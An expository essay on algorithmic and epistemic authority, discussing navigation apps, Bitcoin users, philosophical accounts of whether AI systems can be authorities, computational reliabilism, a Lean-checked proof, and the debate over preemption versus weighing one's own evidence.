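# Algorithmic authority: how people decide whether to accept automated advice

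## What algorithmic authority is

Algorithmic authority is an algorithm's accepted power to direct what people do and believe. A search engine has it when people treat the first result as the answer, and a navigation app has it when drivers follow its route without looking at a map. The phrase spread through a November 2009 blog post by Clay Shirky, an American writer on the internet, and researchers in law, sociology and computing have since adapted it. The concept builds on a much older literature on political authority, which dealt with senates and states, and it is hard to say how much of that work applies to software.

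### The driver and the navigation app

A driver is going home on a motorway through an area she has known for years. Her navigation app displays a new route that leaves the motorway at the next exit and saves six minutes. She knows the exit road runs past a school that is about to let out. She can take the exit or stay on the motorway.

The driver's screen shows automated advice, which is an algorithm's output that a person may follow or reject. In an automated decision, the system acts by itself, as a self-driving car would if it steered for the exit. The distinction isn't sharp, because advice that takes effect unless somebody objects is close to being a decision. For example, Samson and Sumi (2019) note in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* that Waze, a popular navigation app, starts its turn-by-turn guidance at once and leaves drivers to look for alternatives. The driver's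 knowledge about the school is private information, meaning information that is relevant to the choice but that the algorithm lacks.

Trust is an attitude, the belief or feeling that a source is dependable, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the source's output, whatever one thinks of it. The driver may consider the app excellent and still stay on the motorway because of the school. Another driver may distrust the app but take the exit because she is late and has no better idea.

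Deference is narrower than reliance. It means accepting a source's answer because the source gave it. A driver who already planned to take the recommended exit to buy petrol follows the recommended route without deferring, but an observer cannot distinguish this from deference. Engineers who model route guidance face the same problem. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models travellers who take a familiar route when they decline a recommendation. When the familiar route is also the recommended one, the planner cannot tell from the route travellers take whether they meant to comply.

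If the driver stays on the motorway, she overrides the advice, and she can do so without telling anyone. To contest the advice, she would have to challenge it openly, for instance by reporting the route as faulty to the company that runs the app.

In practice, drivers often override navigation apps. Samson and Sumi recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, and compared the roads they took with the first route the app had recommended. On 28 trips (43 percent), the drivers set out on their own regular route, and over all the trips they deviated from the recommendation 153 times. Some kept the app running for traffic news and ignored its directions. One man left Waze on hoping it would learn his usual route to work, but after some months it still hadn't. Waze's authority depended on the situation, and drivers did regard it as authoritative when they were running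 late or expected heavy traffic.

Trips with at least one deviation took about three minutes longer than the app's estimate for its own route, and no driver noticed. This is weak evidence that the drivers should have followed the app's route, because the standard deviation was more than twelve minutes and trips with a single deviation took only about eight seconds longer on average.

Following the app can also go badly. In September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and directed drivers onto a single-track country road. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reported that the traffic left residents of three Perthshire villages unable to get out. The display combined a statement of fact (the road is closed) with a direction (go this way), and a driver who believed the statement had little reason to resist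 the direction. Algorithmic authority therefore includes both theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, and practical authority, which gives them reasons to act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) defines them.

### Shirky and the authority of the group

Shirky was writing about belief. He defined algorithmic authority as the decision to regard an unmanaged process of extracting value from diverse and untrustworthy sources as authoritative, even though no human vouches for the result. His main examples were Wikipedia and PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search rankings. The P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* preserves long extracts from his post.

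Shirky thought such a process gains authority in steps. First, it combines material that nobody has fully vetted, and no manager signs off on the result. Then it produces good results and people come to trust it, but Shirky still called it only a valuable tool at this stage. It becomes an authority when people notice that others in their group trust it too. From then on, the group treats looking something up in Wikipedia as answering the question. Shirky described this with the philosopher John Searle's formula for social facts, "X counts as Y in C." In this case, Wikipedia counts as an acceptable source of answers within that group.

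What other people think of a source matters partly because a source that both sides accept can end an argument, and partly because it affects who gets blamed for a mistake. In a passage that the legal scholar Frank Pasquale quoted in *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, Shirky observed that a person who is wrong "on good authority" is not at fault. The driver who takes the exit and gets stuck outside the school can tell her passengers that the app sent her there, whereas if she stays on the motorway and gets stuck, she can blame only her own judgement.

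Shirky placed sources on a spectrum from good enough to settle a bar bet to good enough for a dissertation defence, and he put most algorithmic sources of 2009 near the bar-bet end. He expected them to move up the spectrum, and they have. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) lists summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications among the tasks for which many people now grant generative AI epistemic authority. That is, they treat it as a source so much better placed than they are that its word gives them special reason to believe. Users in India often treat AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes, according to research by Kapania and colleagues cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026).

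Shirky had doubts about the name, since people also trust spreadsheets with data they cannot inspect by eye, and Wikipedia is hardly an algorithm in the way PageRank is. A more serious problem is his claim that authority is simply a social agreement. This explains how a source comes to have authority but leaves open whether the source deserves it. Shirky used the claim to dismiss the complaint that Wikipedia is not an authoritative source, but a critic may be asking whether people have good reason to accept what it says. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute illustrates the problem with a supporter of Donald Trump who believes that Trump won the 2020 election because he said so on Twitter and many others in her feed confirmed it. She and her group trust the source together, which is all Shirky's account requires, but she has no connection to the procedures for casting, counting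 and announcing votes that give people grounds for trusting a result. The essay argues more broadly that ranking systems push such procedures aside.

### Bitcoin users and the authority of code

*Algorithmic Authority* (Lustig and Nardi, 2015) broadens Shirky's focus on information to include action. It describes algorithmic authority as a legitimate power that algorithms hold over what people do and which information they accept as true. Elsewhere, it defines the term as trust in algorithms to do these things in place of human authority. This second definition differs from the first in treating authority as an attitude and in requiring people to prefer the algorithm to a human, which excludes anyone who listens to both.

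Lustig and Nardi took their idea of authority from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom it meant power that people perceive as legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political philosophers would call this de facto authority, and they ask separately whether the ruler has any right to rule. Lustig and Nardi's definition therefore describes what users accept without endorsing it.

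Lustig and Nardi developed the concept from a study of people who used Bitcoin, a digital currency that no bank or government manages. The users' computers jointly keep a public ledger of all transactions, the blockchain, and software checks each payment against it so that nobody spends the same coin twice. In October 2013 they posted a 36-question survey on two large Bitcoin forums and received 510 responses. In spring 2014 they interviewed 22 of the respondents, half of them by email. All 22 were men, as were 96 percent of survey respondents, and libertarian was the most common political label.

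Many of these users preferred the algorithm to the institutions it might replace. One complained that voters had failed to elect officials who would rein in the Federal Reserve, and said Bitcoin at last let him protect his savings from inflation. A man who had worked in a bank for years thought banks did not serve the public. Another said the way the software functioned "isn't political". Some had practical motives. An Argentine, for example, asked his American employer to pay him in bitcoin to avoid both the official and the black-market exchange rates.

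Yet the same people wanted human judgement as well as the code. Most interviewees often spent two or three hours a day reading about Bitcoin or talking to other users, and they needed to, because no institution told them which services were honest. Mt. Gox, an exchange that had handled 70 percent of all Bitcoin transactions, collapsed in February 2014 with some $480 million of its customers' coins missing. Participants argued that it should have had more oversight.

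Even Bitcoin's ledger has needed people to repair it. A new version of the software accepted a block of transactions that the old version did not recognise. Most miners, whose computers verify transactions in return for new coins, had upgraded, but most ordinary users had not, so the network split into two incompatible ledgers. The operators of the large mining pools met in a chat room and agreed to use their combined computing power to force everyone back onto one ledger. Bitcoin users call this a 51 percent attack. Vitalik Buterin, a prominent member of the community, wrote that the community saw this one as legitimate.

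Bitcoin's code could not determine how far its own authority reached, so users negotiated that among themselves. When the software failed, they let a handful of people overrule it, then went back to relying on it. Their acceptance was also conditional. Some said they would move to another currency if Bitcoin became centralised, while 30 percent of those surveyed were not necessarily opposed to some government regulation, partly because it might make the currency respectable.

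The participants were Bitcoin enthusiasts who answered a survey on enthusiasts' forums, so their preference for algorithms is weak evidence of what other people prefer. The blockchain is also a poor example of advice, since users have no say in whether it accepts or rejects a payment. The finding about human judgement is more likely to apply elsewhere. If people this well disposed to an algorithm still wanted humans to supervise it, less committed users will probably want that too.

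### Power, persuasion and reliability

People can comply with power without accepting it. The philosopher Hannah Arendt (1961) wrote in *Between Past and Future* that "where force is used, authority itself has failed". A courier whose employer docks her pay whenever she leaves the app's route is under the employer's power, so her obedience doesn't show that she accepts the app's advice.

Authority is hard to distinguish from power in workplaces. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI system that recommends how to allocate work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any override. The second arrangement gives the same software more influence. Yasseri and colleagues treat this as a matter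 of authority, because they define authority by decision rights and expectations of compliance and treat legitimacy separately. Under Lustig and Nardi's definition, the new rule adds power, but it adds authority only to the extent that staff consider the arrangement proper. Lustig and Nardi's definition is better for explaining why people accept advice, because decision rights alone cannot distinguish acceptance from grudging obedience.

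Arendt also distinguished authority from persuasion, which takes place between equals and works through argument. A driver who takes an exit because she sees a mile of brake lights is acting on her own evidence. If the app displays "accident ahead" and she can't see an accident, she has a reason to exit, but only on the app's word, so accepting that reason is still deferring to the app. An explanation replaces authority with persuasion only when the user can judge it for herself.

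Arendt quotes the historian Theodor Mommsen, who called the authority of the Roman Senate "more than advice and less than a command". The phrase also fairly describes a navigation app's directions in an unfamiliar city, but the parallel is limited. Arendt thought that authority requires a hierarchy both sides recognise, and she argued that the kind she was describing, rooted in Roman tradition, had vanished from the modern world.

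Authority is different from reliability, which means being right whether or not anyone accepts the answer. An accurate route planner that nobody uses has no authority, and Google Maps had plenty of authority on the A9 while it was wrong. Shirky's post also contains a small example. He told his readers that Khotyn, which is in Ukraine, is a town in Moldova, and asked whether they would take his word for it. *Clay Shirky on trust, Web, algorithms, authority* reproduces the passage.

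Accuracy alone does not make people accept a system's decisions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, criticises accounts of AI governance that reduce authority to performance, because the public also asks what right a system has to decide. Abiri's example is social media, which gave people far more opportunity to publish but still provoked a crisis over who had entitled a few companies to set the rules. For some outputs, accuracy is barely defined. No fact determines, for instance, which news story belongs at the top of a page. Pasquale argued in *Assessing Algorithmic Authority*, his reply to Shirky, that the owners of such systems succeed largely by convincing people that their results are important, and that society's obsession with the top results makes them important. He added that Google kept its ranking rules secret, so outsiders had little chance of assessing their biases.

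### The charge of confusion

The February 2010 blog post *Algorithmic authority: critical reflections* argued that the term combines ideas that should be kept separate. One example was Louis Gray, who missed the news that his sister had had a baby because Facebook's algorithm had left her posts out of his feed. This could mean that the algorithm had lost its authority, or only that it had made a bad selection. The post distinguished the general authority of a method, which draws on the prestige of data and mathematics, from whether a particular result is right. It also separated the claim in a recommendation (this person may be a friend of yours) from the call to action (connect with him). It concluded that users give an algorithm authority by accepting its claim.

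The distinctions are sound, and they show that authority is not a property of the program, as its speed is. They are a weaker objection to the view that authority is a relation between a system and the people who use it. The driver can give her app a general standing, which is why she looks at it every day, and still refuse this exit because of the school. One refusal does little to weaken that standing, and even repeated refusals need not end it. One of Samson and Sumi's drivers avoided a certain road whenever Waze recommended it, because the app had sent him there many times and he had got stuck, yet he still turned it on for every trip and generally followed its route.

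Algorithmic authority doesn't depend only on the individual user. Shirky's groups and the default rules that Yasseri and colleagues describe shape that authority before any single user sees a result. At a firm where the algorithm's schedule is the default, for example, a new employee finds colleagues who already treat it as settled. She can refuse it or argue with it, but other people gave it authority before she arrived.

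## Whether a machine can be an epistemic authority

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having examined the evidence, and few could evaluate it if they tried. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such a belief can be rational, because a person who lacks the evidence may have good reason to think that someone else has it. He thought scientists depended on one another in the same way, and gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone.

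People now get many answers from AI systems. Philosophers disagree about what makes a source deserve the authority people give it, and about whether anything without a mind could deserve it.

### Jäger's definition

In the fullest definition in Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), a source is an epistemic authority for a person if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach some goal, such as knowledge, in a particular subject at a particular time. The source must have this ability because it is in a substantially better position than she is.

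Whether a source is in a better position to know depends on the person it is compared with. If the source is right 80 percent of the time and the person is right 78 percent of the time, Jäger would not normally call it an authority for that person. A very large gap can also cause trouble, since a specialist may rely on background knowledge and vocabulary that a beginner lacks.

The definition includes a subject because a virologist has no special standing on plumbing. It includes a time because authority can end. Jäger takes an example from Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher who thinks an authority's answer should replace one's own reasons (preemption). A doctor who has always given sensible advice one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, and the patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority. The definition includes a goal because a source can be good for one purpose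 and poor for another. Plato's Socrates often had no answer to pass on, but he could help people understand a question better.

"Truly believes" means that the person thinks the source is better placed and is right about that. If her belief were enough, a charlatan would be an authority for his followers, and two people could each be the other's authority on the same subject. If the source's better position were enough, a scientist would be an authority for people who had never heard of her. The accepted authority described by Shirky and by Lustig and Nardi requires only the belief.

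Authority also differs from expertise. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Jäger quotes, defined an expert in 2018 as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and who has very many true beliefs about it in absolute terms. A grandmother who tells her grandchild how fish breathe falls far short of this definition, but she is an authority for the child. An ichthyologist who can't explain anything to children is an expert but not an authority for the child. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can also rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A machine might therefore be an authority for one user but not for another, and it might be an authority without being an expert.

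### Beliefs, reliability and understanding

Goldman defines expertise in terms of true beliefs, so something without beliefs cannot be an expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, cites Goldman for the similar view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgements. On this view, if AI systems have no beliefs, none of them is an epistemic authority.

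Some philosophers reject the premise that AI systems have no beliefs. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, accepts it as a working assumption but notes theories of mind that could allow machines to have mental states, now or later. Chatbots do produce text that looks like reasons, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites studies in which the steps a model wrote out did not always reflect the process that led to its answer. It is therefore doubtful that this text meets the requirement for reasons.

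Functional views reject the other premise, that an authority must have beliefs. They hold that a source is an authority if it is reliably in a much better position than the user to reach the truth. Some AI systems meet this condition, for instance in detecting disease on medical scans, so they count as authorities. Lange adds that opacity doesn't disqualify them, because laypeople often cannot follow a human expert's reasoning either.

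Lange argues for dropping the belief requirement because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. That won't persuade anyone who thinks people are merely using AI as a good instrument. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has a better argument, which Bell summarises. People already defer to things other than AI that have no beliefs or give no testimony, so the usual definition is too narrow. Hauswald proposes that an authority is anything that provides indications of the truth strong enough that a person should believe what they suggest.

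Bell objects that this definition makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. The rings are excellent evidence, but calling them an authority reduces authority to reliability. A defender of the functional view could restore Jäger's condition that the source be able and prepared to help. Tree rings fail this condition because they don't respond to questions, while a diagnostic system could meet it because it assesses the scan a doctor submits. This answers the counterexample if "prepared" can mean "built for the purpose" and doesn't require goodwill.

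The claim that some systems are better placed than people also needs evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a systematic review of studies that reported AI systems outperforming clinicians. The review found that only a tiny fraction of those studies had designs that could support the claim. It criticizes the studies, and the systems may still have been better than the clinicians.

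Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives another argument against machine authority. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not authorities because an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it says, and they cannot. The weak premise is that an authority must be able to take responsibility. Accountability gives an expert a motive to be careful and gives other people some recourse if she is not, but it doesn't put her in a better position to know the answer. Someone who wants only the truth could reasonably prefer the more accurate of two sources, even if only the other could be held accountable.

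Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that high accuracy does not make an AI system an expert whose predictions people are obliged to rely on, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack. They allow AI systems only a weak form of authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich. They think a person and a machine together can have full authority. For example, a radiologist who has learned when to rely on an image classifier may form a hybrid agent with it that is both an expert and an authority.

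This describes skilled professionals well, but it is less helpful for a patient who uses the same classifier at home, because she has no expertise to combine with its answers. If those answers are much better than her own guesses, the functional argument still applies to her, and Ferrario and colleagues' case against machine expertise doesn't refute it.

Bell suspects there may be no fact of the matter about what an epistemic authority is, since philosophers created the category for their own purposes. Classifying two chatbots as epistemic authorities would not help a user choose between them when their answers conflict. It may be more useful to ask what kind of thing an AI system's output is and what would justify believing it.

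### Testimony and instrument readings

When a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless, she invites him to take her word for it. According to one family of theories that Jäger discusses, she also becomes responsible for defending the claim if someone challenges it. If she was careless, the patient can blame her. A thermometer makes no such commitment. The nurse believes its reading because the manufacturer built and calibrated it properly. If the reading is wrong, the fault lies with the manufacturer, the hospital that maintained it or the nurse who misread it.

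Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and Bell assumes that present AI systems cannot do this. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a related difficulty about trust. Philosophers largely agree that scientists who depend on one another's work need to trust one another, not merely rely on one another, and that only people who can answer for their actions can be trusted in this sense. This theory does not cover the opaque AI systems that now do part of the work.

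*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) concludes that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is a good rule for a hospital deciding whether to introduce a diagnostic system, but it looks too strict as a claim about justification. A user with strong evidence that a system is right 99 times in 100 has some reason to believe its next answer, even if nobody accepts responsibility for that answer.

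Treating a machine's output as an instrument reading avoids the problem of intentions and makes it clear that people are responsible. But an instrument usually measures one thing, and its maker can calibrate it against known values, whereas a chatbot answers in ordinary sentences on almost any subject. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

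A washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end is a borderline case of epistemic authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* suggests that the prediction is a kind of testimony, yet the machine's owner can time a few washes and adjust her trust. She can do this because the machine makes the same kind of prediction every day and she soon learns whether it was right. Most questions that people ask a chatbot are not repeated in this way, and people don't soon learn whether the answers were right.

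Several philosophers think the choice between testimony and instrument is too narrow. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI is a new kind of case because it can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Broncano (2025) argues that the authority of such devices comes from their design, data, training and mass use, and that testimony is the wrong model for it. Bell would keep the word "testimony" for people but reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, unless a difference between the two affects the question at hand. For instance, a user choosing between two systems would consider their track records and possible biases, as she would with two experts. She would have to drop the comparison when asking whom to blame, because the difference between a person and a machine matters to that question.

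### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a theory of when people are justified in believing the output of a process they cannot inspect. They were writing about computer simulations, which go through too many steps for a person to check. They call a process opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps that would justify its result. If justification required surveying every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast.

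Computational reliabilism adapts process reliabilism, Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Here the process is a computation, so a researcher's belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation. Because the belief is the researcher's, someone who denies that machines have beliefs, and therefore that they can be authorities, can still accept the theory.

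Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it implements, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing, and a result that appears in all of them is less likely to come from one model's simplifications.
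- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which is rather weak by itself because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

In Goldman's version, a person can be justified without knowing that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, requiring that a researcher who relies on a verification method be able to give reasons for thinking the method is reliable. Those reasons will need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

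Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and compares an algorithm with a microscope. People trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject what they report. A good test score is not enough to justify trusting an algorithm. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 photographs to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of classification, on which 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal on the basis of their face.

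The verdict is surely right, but it is awkward for the theory, because Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, and most of this algorithm's outputs were true on Wu and Zhang's test. He can reply that reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, and he doubts that the score would hold up on a larger and more varied set of faces. Past results are therefore only evidence of reliability, and weak evidence when nobody can explain why the method should work. The philosopher Duede goes further, arguing that neither deep learning's general record in science nor a particular model's past results can justify believing that the model is reliable.

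Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that Durán and Formanek ascribe reliability to the computation alone, when a belief also depends on how the user interprets the output. In their example, a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer may be certain it is a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Schmidt and Blatt also think the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes. Since most users cannot assess any of this themselves, they would have to depend on independent certifiers.

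### A calculator, a proof and a medical answer

A shopkeeper who multiplies two large numbers on a calculator has excellent reason to believe the result. On a belief-based view the calculator is not an authority, but on a functional view it probably is, because he knows it is far better at multiplication than he is. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* says in one place that people don't usually treat calculators as authorities, and in another that many people regularly do. Whether we call the calculator an authority matters little here, since both sides can agree about why he should believe the display. Engineers understand the circuits that add binary digits, manufacturers test them, and anyone can check a result by hand. It is also clear that the manufacturer is responsible for a faulty chip and the shopkeeper for a mistyped number.

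In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody could check it by hand, since just reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann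 Hypothesis*.

Mathematicians can find this proof convincing without believing that Claude is usually right, because Lean rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. The authority lies with Lean, on the kind of grounds that computational reliabilism requires. The part of Lean that accepts or rejects steps is small enough for specialists to examine, and other programs can repeat the check. People still have to confirm that the statement proved is the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean would also accept a valid proof of something else.

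Jäger's definition also makes authority relative to a person and a goal. Lean can be an authority for a mathematician, and the mathematician for a newspaper reader, without Lean being an authority for the reader, who may never have heard of it. Lean's authority is also limited to the goal of knowing whether the theorem is true, since its verdict doesn't help anyone understand why.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. She has no tool that can check the answer as Lean checks a proof. A defender of the belief-based view might say that any authority the chatbot has belongs to the doctors and pharmacologists whose work went into the training data, but none of them wrote this answer or agreed to vouch for it. On a functional view, the chatbot may be an authority for her but not for her pharmacist, depending on how often each would get such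 questions right without it.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou raise a doubt specific to medicine. They adopt the view that doctors' authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, and they argue that medical AI uses a different method. This difference matters a good deal if the woman wants to understand her treatment, but less if she only wants to know whether the combination is safe, provided there is good evidence that the chatbot answers such questions correctly.

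Evidence that a medical chatbot is reliable would have to come from tests on the kind of question a patient is asking, with patients phrasing it in their own words. A high score on medical exams is weaker evidence, because an exam question contains the facts needed to answer it and a patient may leave them out. If a hospital runs the tests, offers the chatbot to its patients and accepts responsibility for mistakes, a patient has both evidence of reliability and someone to hold to account. Even then, the tests cover her case only if she has given the chatbot the relevant facts. If she has kidney disease and hasn't mentioned it, she has reason to doubt the answer, however reliable the chatbot has been in the past.

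## Whether advice should replace or join the user's own reasons

Suppose the woman does tell the chatbot about her kidney disease, and it advises her to avoid ibuprofen. She has taken ibuprofen for years and felt fine, but she has good evidence that the chatbot is far more reliable on such questions than she is. She could let its advice replace her own reasons, which would be preemption, or treat her own experience as a reason against it.

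The main alternative to preemption is the total evidence view, which holds that a person should treat an authority's answer as one strong reason and combine it with her own. The debate grew out of a theory of government, and most of it concerns human experts.

### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's commands displace some of the reasons people would otherwise act on. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in 2012. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) explains the view with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops without weighing her hurry against the cost of a ticket. She still knows she is late, but she no longer considers it in deciding whether to stop.

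Zagzebski's version is stronger than Raz's. Raz thought a command displaced only the reasons against obeying it, so someone who obeys the law against killing may also refrain because killing is wrong. Dormandy (2018) points out in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?* that, for Zagzebski, an authority's belief also displaces a person's own reasons for holding the same belief. According to a review of her book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Zagzebski also allows an authority to be an object or even a strategy, so her account doesn't exclude machines.

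The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. Raz imagined a person deciding whether to sell some shares, who knows only that a financial expert gets such decisions right more often than she does. The argument runs as follows:

1. On questions of this kind, the expert is wrong less often than the person.
2. The person has no other relevant information, so she cannot tell when the expert is wrong.
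3. If she forms her own judgement and merely gives the expert's extra weight, she will sometimes still go against the expert.
4. When she does, she will be wrong more often than the expert.
5. She will therefore do best if she lets the expert's judgement replace her own every time.

Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green on about 75 percent of the trials, so they are right only 62.5 percent of the time if their guesses are otherwise random.

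Arithmetic shows how much of the argument is sound. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 percent of the time, while the user is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and that the machine and the user err independently. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 63, only the machine on 27, only the user on 7, and neither on 3. They disagree on 34 questions, and the machine is right on 27 of those, or 79 percent. They agree on 66 and are right on 63 of those, or 95 percent.

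The user should therefore adopt the machine's answer even when she disagrees with it. If she kept her own answer in half of the disagreements, she would get 80 questions right instead of 90 (steps 3 and 4). But her own view should still affect how confident she is. If she ignored it, she would be 90 percent confident every time, which is too confident when she disagrees with the machine and not confident enough when she agrees.

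Step 5 therefore goes too far, as Lackey points out. A person can weigh an expert's judgement alongside her own reasons, find that it always outweighs them, and follow the expert every time. She would get the same 90 questions right without letting the expert's judgement replace her reasons. Lackey also rejects step 2, since people often do have other information. Someone who follows an expert except when she knows the expert is wrong will do better than someone who never makes exceptions.

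Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects this argument for it. The shareholder must sell or keep her shares, whereas a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the user in the example believes the machine only when she agrees with it, she forms 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, compared with 90 and 10 if she always believes it. When they disagree, the machine is right 27 times and wrong 7 times. If suspending judgement counts as zero, she should therefore suspend it in these cases when a false belief is more than about 3.9 times as bad as a true one is good.

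Keren acknowledges in a footnote that what someone should do can also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the machine classifies a mole as harmless and a doctor with the user's 70 percent accuracy thinks it is cancer, there is still a 21 percent chance of cancer on these assumptions. The doctor's disagreement raises the chance of cancer enough that she should order a biopsy, even though the machine's answer is still more likely to be right.

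Keren has another objection to Zagzebski's standard, which allows a person to defer when she judges that deferring is more likely to give her the truth than working out the answer herself. In the example, Ignorant Al knows that he will probably get a question wrong and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to. To be justified in believing Sue, Al needs grounds for thinking that she has good reasons for her belief. It isn't enough that his own guess would be worse. The same applies to a chatbot that is right more often than a user on a subject where both are usually wrong.

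### Objections to discarding one's own reasons

Dormandy imagines a botanist leading a hiker through a meadow and telling him that the purple flowers there are Bavarian gentians. If the hiker had already identified them from a field guide, then according to Zagzebski he should now believe it only because the botanist does. Dormandy objects that he would be giving up good support for his belief. She argues that when an informed amateur considers a claim in a field that outsiders can partly understand, the claim is more probable given both the expert's belief and the amateur's own evidence than given the expert's belief alone. Jäger had made a similar objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), where he found preemption especially hard to defend when the person and the authority already agree.

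Keren replies, in an earlier paper that Dormandy quotes, that the hiker would be counting the same evidence twice, because the botanist has presumably looked at the petals too. Jäger doubts this, because when the hiker learns that an expert relies on the same petals, he gains new information, namely that his reason was a good one.

Both sides can be right about different cases. In the example of the machine and the user, agreement raised the probability that the answer was right to 95 percent because their errors were independent. But suppose the user has learned everything she knows from the machine and remembers it imperfectly, so that she gives its answer 75 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She is still right 70 percent of the time, but the machine's answer is 90 percent likely to be right whether she agrees or not. Treating her view as additional evidence would count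 the machine's answer twice.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann built a more limited version of preemption on this point. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann compares an expert's judgement with a colleague's report that some red-looking objects are under a red lamp. The report doesn't show that the objects aren't red, but it makes their appearance useless as evidence. In his main example, a schoolgirl learns that Einstein rejected absolute simultaneity, the idea that whether two events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who observes them. Einstein has almost certainly considered the everyday experience that makes her doubt him, and he can weigh it better than she can. If she adds that experience to his verdict, her confidence will move away from his and probably become less rational.

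Grundmann says this holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is drawing on something outside the field, or that the evidence permits several equally rational answers. He thinks laypeople dealing with experts usually meet these conditions. That is plausible for a schoolgirl dealing with Einstein, but much less so for a driver using an app that has no data on when the school lets out.

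Experts can also lack evidence that a layperson has. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly another route at 5,500 feet and left without explaining. Bocheński complied, though he had no sign that the instructor had considered his calculations.

Constantin and Grundmann reply that a question falls outside an expert's domain when a layperson can answer it by a method as good as the expert's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and a layperson looks at a clear sky and sees nothing, she may therefore rely on what she saw. Jäger objects that the question would also have fallen outside the domain if she had seen the comet, so the astronomer would have lost his authority even though his prediction was right. The objection shows that this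 way of defining a domain is awkward, but both sides agree about what the layperson should do.

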